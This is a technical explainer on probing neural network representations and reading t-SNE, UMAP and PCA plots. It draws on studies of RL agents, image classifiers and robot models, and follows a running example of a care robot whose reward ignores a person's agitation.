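Detours were harder to recover from the agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and the decoders made systematic errors on excursions, the parts of a path that roughly form a loop. The researchers conclude that the memory keeps only the features relevant to reaching the goal. Someone who paces from the armchair to the door and back also traces a loop. If the robot's reward depends only on where that person ends up, its memory may lose the pacing in the same way, although Wijmans and colleagues studied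 the agent's own path, not another person's.

A decoder could use the blind agents' memories to draw a map of free space that overlapped with the true map by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network. But the researchers found no conclusive evidence that such a map could be decoded from the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that the agents with a camera could solve the task in simpler ways. Similarly, a care robot that can always see where the person is now may have little use for a record of how the person has been moving.

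### What probes found in trained agents

Anand and colleagues also made an early attempt to measure what reward-trained agents represent. They trained PPO agents on 22 Atari games for 50 million steps each, froze the encoders, and trained linear probes to predict variables from the games' memory, such as object positions, the score and the number of lives. They compared the results with those from an encoder with random weights and from a rule that always gave the most common answer.

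| Source of the prediction | Mean F1 over 22 games | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Encoder of a trained PPO agent | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Encoder trained on the variables themselves | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The trained agents scored below the untrained encoder in 20 of the 22 games. An encoder trained on the variables themselves could extract most of them from the same kind of input, so the low scores were not due to information missing from the frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never scored a point, and its encoder had lost nearly all the information that could be read from the untrained encoder.

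The Pong agent, though, averaged 21 points, the best possible score, with a policy that was a single linear layer on top of the probed features. It could hardly have played so well if those features contained nothing about the ball. But the probe had to predict an exact value out of 256, while the agent only had to decide which way to move. A layer can therefore encode a feature but still get a low probe score because it lacks the necessary detail. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

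Later probes of visual agents score higher on some features tied to the task, though they don't repeat this comparison. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), a linear probe on a PPO agent's encoder predicted which of 22 achievements would come next in the game Crafter with 44.9% accuracy, compared with 4.5% for random guessing. The paper still treats this as a weakness, since an agent would benefit from knowing its next goal more reliably. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), probes predicted the arrangement of a sliding puzzle from trained agents' encoders. Agents with higher probe accuracy tended to learn faster, and accuracy fell as the pool of puzzle images grew.

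By contrast, in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, linear probes on two networks trained to predict the game itself recovered the ball's position in Pong with R² values of 0.97 and 0.98. These scores aren't directly comparable with the PPO agent's F1 of 0.09, because R² gives credit for near misses and F1 doesn't. But drawing the next frame requires a more exact ball position than moving a paddle does.

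### Features that survive without being useful

Image classifiers can retain some information that their task doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen generated images of coloured, textured shapes in which the three features were uncorrelated. They trained networks to classify one feature, then trained linear probes to decode all three. The probes decoded the trained feature more accurately than in an untrained network, unless accuracy was already at its ceiling. They decoded the irrelevant features less accurately than in an untrained network, but still above the chance level of 14.3%. Accuracy on the irrelevant features was highest in the last convolutional layer and fell in the layers after it.

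Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that information not needed for the task also survives in networks trained on photographs. They trained networks on simple tasks, then trained a small nonlinear probe to predict a different attribute from the 64-unit last hidden layer. They call a network's ability to recognise attributes outside its task "overlearning".

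| Trained task | Attribute the probe predicted | Most common answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender of a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 scene types | 1.4% | 31.0% |

The trained label explains only a little of this. A person's identity determines the gender label, and a scene's type determines whether it is indoors, so a layer that held only the two-way label could at most double the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, to just under 3%. Race is a clearer case because it was almost uncorrelated with gender in the data. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender network on faces of a single race, the probe still identified race with 61% to 62% accuracy on faces of four races.

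They also tried to remove the attributes during training. They argue from the results that overlearning is intrinsic to some tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Under one method, a probe could still identify people 30.2% of the time. Under another, the probe's accuracy on scene types fell to 2.3%, no better than guessing from the indoor or outdoor label alone. Accuracy on the main task fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. So for scenes at least, a network could do its task almost as well with hardly any of the extra information, though it kept that information when training didn't push it to remove it.

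### What decides between the two outcomes

Race, identity and colour are all visible in a single image, and much of the evidence for them is in the same edges, shades and textures that the network uses for its training task. Song and Shmatikov found that the early layers of a network trained on gender closely resembled those of a network trained on race or identity. A feature built from these shared parts can remain in the representation even when the task doesn't need it.

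A feature that a network must compute from its inputs is more easily lost than the inputs themselves. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with bit strings, probes could reliably recover the exclusive-or only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. A probe could still recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature built from it was useless for the task. Activity level must also be computed from other features, since it depends on how the person's posture and position change between frames.

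Usefulness for the task and ease of extraction therefore matter together. For a care robot whose reward ignores activity, these results suggest the following, though no one has tested it on such a robot:

| Feature | What the network needs | Likely result in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | One frame | Weakened but still decodable |
| Movement within 0.2 seconds | A comparison of stacked frames | Uncertain, and more likely to survive in earlier layers |
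| Activity level over ten seconds | Memory of many frames | Decodable only through correlates such as posture or place |

The middle row is uncertain because frame stacking may make movement easier to extract than an exclusive-or. A convolutional network's first layer sums the four frames with different weights, so some of its units respond to change even before training. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the features that were easiest to read from an untrained network were also the ones that training favoured when several features predicted the label. They suggest examining untrained networks to predict, with little computation, which features a network might use.

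The care robot's engineer could do this by running the same clips through a copy of the network with random weights. If a probe can decode activity level from the copy but not from the trained network, training has probably suppressed it or made it harder to decode. If the probe fails on both, the engineer should check how many seconds of movement the frames cover before concluding that the reward is the cause.

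## What does it show if a t-SNE or UMAP plot has no cluster for the feature?

A missing cluster shows very little on its own. t-SNE and UMAP both arrange points according to which representations are near neighbours, and a feature can be easy to read from a layer yet have almost no effect on which points are neighbours. The care robot's plot has clusters for bed, armchair and doorway, but the colours for activity are randomly mixed. The plot would look like this if the layer had no information about activity, but it could also look like this if a linear probe could read activity with 93% accuracy.

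### How t-SNE arranges the points

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, dates from 2008. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps formally. For each point i, the algorithm computes a probability for every other point j, which is high if j is near and low if it is far away:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

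Here xᵢ is the representation of image i, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two representations, and the sum runs over every point k except i. The scale σᵢ sets how fast the probability falls with distance. If σᵢ = 1 and the only other points are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from point i, their probabilities are about 81%, 18% and 1%.

The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ until the entropy of the point's probabilities equals log₂ of the perplexity. Equal probabilities for k neighbours give a perplexity of k, and the three probabilities above give about 1.7. Because each point has its own σᵢ, points in crowded and sparse regions end up with the same effective number of neighbours. The plot therefore loses much of the difference in density.

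The algorithm then averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n points, and computes a matching quantity from the positions y in the plot:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Finally, it moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of numbers:

loss = Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

In the early steps it multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant above 1, a trick called early exaggeration, which pulls neighbours into tight groups.

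In this loss, a pair of neighbours that the plot has separated, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, adds 0.023 to the sum. A pair with the values reversed, non-neighbours that the plot has put side by side, adds −0.002. This second mistake increases the loss only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a high value for one pair leaves less for the others. The plot therefore preserves neighbours much better than it preserves larger distances.

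### How UMAP and PCA differ

UMAP begins with a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours and uses a different loss from t-SNE, but the two methods often produce similar plots. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) describes both as balancing attraction between neighbours against repulsion between other points. Strengthening the attraction in t-SNE produces a range of plots, including some like UMAP's, with more visible connections between clusters.

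PCA is linear, so each axis of the plot is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, chosen to capture as much variance as possible. The same data always give the same plot. PCA can shrink the distance between two points but never stretch it, so a gap between two groups on the plot also exists in the layer. But clusters that are separate in the layer can overlap on the plot if two dimensions don't have room for them all.

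Coda and colleagues show both behaviours on ten artificial clusters, all equally far apart in ten dimensions. The clusters overlapped heavily in the PCA plot. t-SNE separated them but placed some in a ring around the others, although none was more central in the original space. Likewise, if the care robot's armchair cluster appears between the bed and doorway clusters, its position may be meaningless.

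### A feature that is easy to read and hard to see

In an invented example, the care robot's layer has 512 activations, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer has 1,000 clips each of calm and active people, and the two groups' averages are 3 standard deviations apart along a single direction. The best linear reader puts its cut-off halfway along that direction, 1.5 standard deviations from each average. Because the variation is normally distributed, the reader classifies 93.3% of clips correctly.

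t-SNE uses distances across all 512 directions. Two clips from the same group differ along each direction by a random amount with variance 2, so their mean squared distance is 2 × 512 = 1,024. For clips from different groups it is 1,024 + 3² = 1,033. But individual squared distances vary around these averages with a standard deviation of √(8 × 512) = 64, about seven times the difference between them.

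A clip is closer to a random clip from its own group than to a random clip from the other group only about 55% of the time. About 60% of its 30 nearest neighbours belong to its own group. A majority vote of these neighbours would still be right about 80% of the time, so the group can usually be recovered from them. But with so many neighbours from the other group, a t-SNE plot might show at most a slight drift in colour.

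The outcome depends heavily on how many directions the noise occupies. Activations in real layers are usually correlated, so the noise may be concentrated in far fewer directions than there are units:

| Directions with noise | Mean squared distance within a group | Across groups | Spread | Difference as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,024 | 1,033 | 64 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 100 | 109 | 20 | 0.45 |
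| 10 | 20 | 29 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 2.25 |

The best linear reader scores 93.3% in every row. Only the visibility of the groups changes.

The 511 irrelevant directions hide the two groups because the amount they add to the squared distances varies from pair to pair, not because it is large on average. Bergam and colleagues point out that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's results unchanged. The extra factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) appears in every term in the numerator and denominator of p(j|i), so it cancels. If the irrelevant directions added exactly 1,022, their average contribution, to every squared distance, the groups would be as visible as if those directions didn't exist.

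PCA would do better here. The variance along the direction that separates the groups is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, compared with 1 in every other direction, so with 2,000 clips the first component would nearly align with that direction. The plot would show two overlapping groups. But if the layer also encoded place, with bed, armchair and doorway 10 standard deviations apart from one another, those differences would take up both axes and the activity groups would disappear. The linear reader would still be right 93.3% of the time, as long as place and activity vary along separate directions.

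### Plots of game-playing agents

The 2015 work on the Atari-playing network included a t-SNE plot of the network's activations. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) developed this into a method for studying agents. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and applied t-SNE. They also extracted features by hand from the game frames, such as the ball's position or the number of bricks left, and coloured the same map by each feature in turn.

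In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, the map had separate clusters for carving a tunnel through the wall and for keeping the ball above it. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, the map divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver on board. The agent behaved differently with a diver on board, since it would later surface for air. But having a diver did not raise its estimates of future reward, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. So even a clear cluster for divers did not mean the agent had learned what divers were worth.

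Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), who are not the team behind the bisimulation encoders, raised several problems with this approach in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*. Atari scenes are fixed, so states may cluster because their pixels are similar. The method also needs a lot of manual work, and t-SNE is unstable. They used games that generate new levels each time. In one of them, CoinRun, they plotted nearly 25,000 states from an ordinary PPO agent and found no clear clusters. For a modified agent, changing the random seed or halving the number of states drastically rearranged the t-SNE plot.

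The modification was a small network that maps the layer to two dimensions, together with eight movable points that divide this map into clusters. Zhang and colleagues trained both alongside the policy. The map stayed the same when they changed the seed or the number of states, and its clusters corresponded to behaviours such as preparing to jump to a higher ledge. Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters and rated three statements about how consistent and informative they were. Average ratings ranged from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5.

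Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents group states by meaning on their own, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the map is stable. They explain that training the parts together packs each cluster more tightly, both in the map and in the layer itself, and they chose the number of clusters in advance. The unmodified agents scored about as well as the modified ones, which suggests that an agent can play well without clusters that t-SNE would reveal.

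### When a probe finds what a plot does not show

Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, tested both probing and t-SNE on language models. They trained a small nonlinear probe to classify sentences from 768 activations, and compared it with a classifier that used only word frequencies. The probe was highly accurate on some representations that showed no visible clusters in a t-SNE plot, so the researchers recommend probing before looking for clusters.

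Although the probe succeeded, the representations may encode only sentence length, as Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge. The probe was consistently better than the word-frequency classifier at telling complex sentences from simple ones, but the complex English sentences averaged about 25 words and the simple ones 14.

They also produced clusters by removing sentences. When the task was to tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones, the probe was right 58% of the time and the word-frequency classifier 66%, and the t-SNE plot showed no clusters. They then found the two sentences from opposite classes that were farthest apart, and in each class kept the sentences nearest to that class's sentence in the pair or farthest from the other one. This removed half the sentences, and t-SNE then showed separate clusters for the two classes. An engineer who discards "unclear" clips before plotting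 could create clusters the same way by accident.

Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that clear clusters guarantee that a probe will succeed. This is true if the clusters exist in the full layer and the probe is flexible enough. A linear probe could still fail, as it did on the two codes for the moving hand, whose four combinations form separate clusters.

Another group of experiments shows why a plot may leave out a feature that a network computes perfectly. The network in which an easy feature explained ten times as much variance as a hard one comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. With only the top two principal components of its last hidden layer, the network still got the easy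 feature right every time but could only guess the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature.

They then trained networks on the hard feature together with one to four easy ones. With one easy feature, the hard one appeared along the third principal component, and each additional easy feature moved it one component lower. With few easy features, t-SNE did better than PCA, and the groups for the hard feature were plainly visible. With four, a viewer without the labels would have struggled to notice it. The researchers expect that in a realistic network with tens or hundreds of features, easy ones would completely obscure some important complex ones in any typical plot.

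The hard feature was important despite its small share of the variance. When the researchers shifted the activations along either feature's direction, they could flip the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other. Flipping the hard feature's answer took a smaller shift.

Activity level could take up little variance for several reasons. Lampinen and colleagues found that features took up less variance when the network learned them later or when they were present in only 10% of the training data instead of 50%. Agitation may be rare in the care robot's experience too. In the last convolutional layer of image networks, whether two objects matched took up less variance than the properties of a single object. Activity level also depends on a comparison, in this case between frames. But that difference had mostly disappeared by the last hidden layer, and one type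 of image network represented shape more strongly than colour even though shape was harder to learn. Low variance could therefore plausibly explain a missing cluster, but an engineer can't assume that it does.

### How preparation changes the number of clusters

An engineer might hope to avoid a plot's distortions by running a clustering algorithm on the full representations. Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* for GR00T N1.5, a robot model that takes a camera image, an instruction and the robot's joint positions. They collected 24,000 representations, 1,000 from each of 24 tasks, and repeatedly merged the closest ones until no two groups were within a set distance.

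| Preparation | Average number of clusters | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,704 | 0.08 |
| Attention weighting | 3,835 | 0.14 |
| PCA to 100 dimensions | 26 | 0.13 |
| Attention weighting and PCA | 7 | 0.16 |

Without preparation, the average cluster had about 1.5 members, which Wulff and colleagues attribute to high dimensionality. The silhouette score compares distances within clusters to distances between them, and ranges from −1 to 1. The best average score was 0.16, which indicates weak separation.

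The rows don't measure quite the same thing. The weighting replaces the action decoder's activations, which start out as noise, with image and instruction activations scaled by how much attention the decoder gives them. The researchers also tuned the merging distance for each layer and method. The result of seven clusters therefore depends on these choices as well as on the model, and so would a finding of no cluster for activity.

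Wulff and colleagues report that clusters in the action decoder differed in when they occurred within a task and in how the robot's arms were positioned. They note that their method has more difficulty capturing movement and other changes over time, because it derives the cluster descriptions from still images. They also had only short clips. These are limits of the labels and the data, so a missing cluster for "moving quickly" would not show that the robot model ignores movement.

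### When t-SNE is sure to keep clusters

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE preserves some clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that early exaggeration pulls the members of each well-separated cluster together. This didn't rule out several clusters collapsing into one, as Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) point out in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*. They ruled it out by also tracking the clusters' centres.

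Their theorem covers round clusters, meaning that most squared distances within a cluster are close to a single value b. The squared distance between points in different clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values, where γ measures how much the distances within a cluster vary. Each cluster must also have at least a tenth of the average number of points per cluster. Under these conditions, t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably gives a plot in which each point is at most half as far from the other points in its cluster as from any point outside it.

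For round normal distributions in d dimensions, the required distance between centres grows as d^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because the spread of squared distances grows as √d, so the squared separation must also grow as √d to stand out. With 512 dimensions, d^(1/4) is about 4.8, already more than the 3 standard deviations between calm and active people in the invented example. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the plot will show them as separate clusters.

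An older result, *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding Separates Well-Separated Clusters* (Shaham and Steinerberger, 2017), covers t-SNE's predecessor and a variant of t-SNE. To guarantee that the plot separates n clusters of diameter at most 1, it requires them to be at least √(5 log n) apart. In the paper's experiments, clusters closer than this began to mix in the plot but kept their overall arrangement. According to Arora and colleagues, the guarantee is useful only when there are many more clusters than points in each, which wouldn't be the case with three places and thousands of images.

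If the plot has no cluster for activity, the most an engineer can conclude from the theorem in Arora and colleagues is that the groups for activity probably weren't round, compact and widely separated in the layer. Even this assumes that the engineer's data and settings match the theorem's. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found that real datasets often violate the theorem's assumptions. In some real data, t-SNE failed to show strong clusters even after they tuned its settings. A run with a lower loss could also show the clusters less clearly, so an engineer can't just pick the run with the lowest loss.

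### False, split and missing groups

The guarantee also doesn't cover clusters that appear in the plot but barely exist in the layer. A constant added to every squared distance cancels out in t-SNE, so Bergam and colleagues could take any clustered dataset and construct another with the same t-SNE plots but arbitrarily weak clusters. When they did this with measurements of 2,638 blood cells, the order of the distances stayed the same, but the differences between them became tiny.

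Conversely, tiny changes in the data can produce very different plots. When the researchers took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%, the t-SNE plot depended strongly on which changes they made. Points in high dimensions are often nearly equidistant, as in the invented example, where squared distances typically vary by only 6%.

In one of their tests, adding a single point at the average of the data destroyed two clear clusters in the plot. In the 512-direction example, the squared distance from the average to any clip is about 514, half the 1,024 between two clips, so a point added there becomes the nearest neighbour of every clip. This may explain the test result.

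Outliers can also disappear. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in practice it often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. If the care robot had seen only a few episodes of severe agitation, the plot might put them among the calm armchair clips even if their representations were very unusual.

Plots can also split one group into several. In *TopoMap* (Doraiswamy, Tierny and colleagues, 2020), t-SNE, UMAP and two older methods split connected groups of points or mixed them together. TopoMap itself avoids this because, when all points within some distance are linked and that distance gradually increases, the same groups merge at the same distances in the plot and in the full space. But this guarantee covers groups connected by short links, and the calm and active clips in the invented example would probably merge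 almost as soon as the distance starts to increase.

### A gradient instead of a cluster

Activity level is continuous, and most people fall somewhere between perfectly still and constantly moving. A layer could represent it accurately as a smooth change along some direction, with no gaps to separate the points into clusters. In the earlier layer with two activations, one for place and one for activity, a PCA plot of the raw values would show three narrow strips. If the points were coloured by activity level on a continuous scale, the colour would change smoothly from calm to active along each strip. An engineer who looked only for separate clusters would miss this gradient.

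t-SNE may not preserve such a gradient. Earlier work that Bergam and colleagues cite found that it is better at showing clusters than at showing continuous structure. Coda and colleagues add that early exaggeration can form false clusters if it runs too long on weakly clustered data, so a smooth range of activity could end up in pieces.

The colours in the care robot's plot were mixed, with no gradient or clusters. This makes it less likely that activity is the main difference between images of the same place. The network could still encode activity, but more weakly than differences in posture, clothing or light.

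### Checks before reading anything into the plot

The easiest check is to recolour the same plot, using a continuous scale for activity and then other features such as time of day, brightness and posture. The engineer should also make a new plot from the armchair clips alone. Place varies little within them, so weaker features are more likely to appear. A cluster's apparent meaning needs checking too. In one game, Zhang and colleagues found a cluster that seemed to represent reaching a mushroom at the right-hand edge of the level. But the agent also stayed in that cluster while pacing back and forth on a ledge with a wall on the right and no mushroom.

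Next, the engineer should repeat the plot with several random seeds, perplexities such as 10, 30 and 100, and random halves of the clips. A pattern that appears in only one run is probably an artefact. The engineer should report every run, because choosing the most attractive one is another way to produce clusters at will.

A more informative check is to find each clip's 30 nearest neighbours in the full layer, count how many share its activity label, and repeat the count with shuffled labels. In the 512-direction example, this would give about 60% against 50%, a clear difference over 2,000 clips even if the plot showed nothing. The neighbours must come from other recordings, because the nearest one is otherwise often the previous moment of the same video, which trivially has the same label. A count no better than the shuffled one would still not show that the feature is missing, since enough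 noisy directions make the neighbours useless even when the best linear reader still gets 93.3%.

The last check uses the labels to choose what to plot. The engineer subtracts the average representation of the calm clips from that of the active clips and plots clips along the resulting direction, which is already a simple linear probe. The plotted clips must be different from those used to find the direction. With 50 clips of each kind and 512 noisy activations, this method would correctly separate about 99% of the clips used to find the direction even if the layer contained no information about activity, but only 50% of new clips. If the groups differed by 3 standard deviations, it would get about 80% of new clips right with 50 clips of each kind, and about 92% with 1,000 of each.

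## How does a probe test for a hidden variable such as agitation?

Unlike a t-SNE plot, a probe learns from labels, so it can find a feature that barely affects the distances between representations.

In a hypothetical study, the care robot's engineer films 100 ten-second clips of each of 20 people. Raters label 30% of the clips agitated and the rest calm. The raters' mistakes limit how well any probe can score. The engineer then freezes the network so the test can't change it, runs the clips through it and saves the activations from several layers.

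The last hidden layer isn't always the best one to probe. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), a study of robot policies that act on images and instructions, reports that the signals most critical to the action often peak well before the final visual representation. If the engineer tries many layers, they should choose the best one using data from some people and report its score on data from others, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

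Each clip also covers many time steps, each with its own representation. The engineer can probe these representations individually or average them over the clip. Averaging preserves posture and place but can erase movement, since a person rocking back and forth may have nearly the same average as a person sitting upright. Adding the average size of the change between successive representations would restore information about movement. But the engineer would have computed those changes, so a good score wouldn't show that any single representation contains agitation.

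### The probe and its score

The usual linear probe for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression. It turns the activations h into a probability p that the person is agitated:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight per activation, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 0, the probability is 50%, and if it is 1.1, the probability is 75%. Training looks for the weights that minimise

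−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for an agitated clip and 0 for a calm one. The sum grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training clips. A small nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer of perhaps ten units between the activations and the output.

A simple recovery score compares the probe's accuracy with the share of the most common label:

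recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

Suppose 70% of the test clips are calm and the probe is right on 85% of all the test clips. Always answering "calm" gets 30% of the clips wrong and the probe gets 15% wrong, so the probe removes half the errors and its recovery score is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a similar score, but its baseline is the error of the same kind of probe trained on randomly shuffled targets.

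How much a probe recovers depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, a rule based only on the time of day was right 76.7% of the time. Against that baseline, a probe with 85% accuracy would recover 0.36 instead of 0.5.

The recovery score is also misleading when agitation is rare. Suppose only 5% of clips show agitation, and a probe correctly identifies 80% of the agitated clips and 90% of the calm ones. Its accuracy is 89.5%, below the 95% for always answering "calm", so its recovery score is −1.1 even though it catches most of the agitation. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on agitated clips and its accuracy on calm clips, is 85%, compared with 50% for always answering "calm". The engineer should report balanced accuracy alongside the recovery score.

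### Testing on new people

Suppose that five of the 20 people are agitated in 90% of their clips and the other 15 in 10%, which gives 30% overall. If the engineer splits the clips at random, nearly everyone appears in both the training and the test clips. A probe that only identified people, perhaps by their hair or armchair, could then predict each person's usual state. It would be right 90% of the time, for a recovery score of 0.67, without detecting any change in anyone's agitation. This method would be useless for people outside the training clips.

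The engineer should therefore put all of a person's clips in either the training set or the test set. If five test people were drawn at random, there would be a 19% chance of including none of the five who are often agitated. A better plan is to form five groups of four, each with one often-agitated person, and test on each group in turn after training on the rest. The scores still come from only 20 people, however many clips there are, so the engineer should report how much the scores vary from person to person.

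Splitting by person also keeps neighbouring clips together. If the robot serves only one person, the engineer has to split by episode instead, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. They trained linear probes on all 33 layers of the robot model OpenVLA to predict facts such as whether a bowl was on a plate. They kept each episode whole, so that no probe was tested on frames from an episode it had trained on. They also dropped any label that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, because a probe could be right almost every time by always giving the same answer.

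Accuracy was above 90% at most layers. But Lu and colleagues warn that most objects started in the same place in every task, which made prediction much easier. Keeping the training and test episodes separate doesn't help much if they are nearly identical.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to name each word's part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word had a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by learning the assignment word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

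| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have got much of its score by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

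For the care robot, the control task would give each person one random label. The engineer has to score the probe on new clips of people in the training data, since no probe can predict a random label for someone new. High control accuracy would mean the probe can easily identify people from the layer.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a second control. Its probes predict whether a language model's intermediate state can lead to a correct answer, which the state's position in the reasoning already partly predicts. The researchers shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in their main analysis did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. The care robot's engineer could shuffle each person's labels among that person's own clips. A probe that only told people apart would still score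 90% on familiar people after this shuffle, so a probe trained on the true labels has to score higher than that.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 94% on the real task and 74% on the control task. This made it the least selective of the methods compared, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe, because a representation that distinguishes words clearly also makes random labels easier to learn. Low selectivity on the care robot might therefore mean that the layer identifies people well, not that it does not encode agitation.

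### Baselines that skip the trained network

The untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline here too. If a probe on the copy scores as well as a probe on the trained network, training did not make agitation easier to read. The engineer should also try probes on the raw pixels and on a simple measure of motion, such as the average change in brightness between frames. If the motion measure alone predicts agitation with 80% accuracy, its recovery score is 0.33, and the network probe's 0.5 may mostly reflect how much the person moves. To find out whether the activations add anything beyond motion, the engineer can compare a probe on the motion measure alone with a probe on the motion measure plus the activations.

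The study of Atari simulators, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, shows how much these baselines matter. Of its two networks, IRIS converts each image into 16 tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. The researchers took 10,000 frames per game and trained linear and small nonlinear probes to predict variables from the game's memory. These are the R² values for Breakout, at the best layer for each variable:

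| Source and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

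The networks' best results are for the paddle and the score, but the raw-pixel row shows that a probe can read both almost perfectly from the pixels. Those results therefore show only that the networks kept information that was already easy to read. The ball's position is better evidence that the networks made something easier to read.

Even so, the pixel baseline for the ball is probably too weak. A score of −1.31 is far worse than guessing the average, so the probe fitted patterns in the training frames that didn't hold in the test frames. With a stronger penalty on large weights, it should score at least about 0, and perhaps well above it, since a weighted sum of the pixels could give the ball's exact position if nothing else moved. The networks' scores of 0.81 and 0.85 are still clearly above 0, but the gap of more than 2 in the table exaggerates their advantage.

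### How powerful should the probe be?

The argument for a simple probe is that its accuracy depends more on the representation and less on what the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang got almost the same accuracy from a linear probe as from a large nonlinear one, with much less memorising. Barez and colleagues recommend using the least expressive probe unless the researcher can justify a more complex one.

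Pimentel and colleagues argued for using a strong probe on the grounds that a weaker one underestimates the information in the layer. In Breakout, the choice made little difference at the best layers, where the nonlinear probes gained at most 0.10 over linear ones. But at the DIAMOND layer described earlier, only the nonlinear probe could find the ball.

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the research goal should determine the choice of probe. Researchers who want to find out whether the next part of the network could use a feature need a probe that resembles that part. Linear probes are often used for this purpose, but most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear.

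The care robot's engineer can therefore choose a probe that matches what the network does next. The last hidden layer feeds the action scores through weighted sums, so a linear probe fits it. Earlier layers feed into nonlinear steps, so a small nonlinear probe fits them better. If a linear probe on the last hidden layer scored 71% and a nonlinear one scored 85%, the layer would contain information about agitation, but mostly in a form that the weighted sums couldn't isolate.

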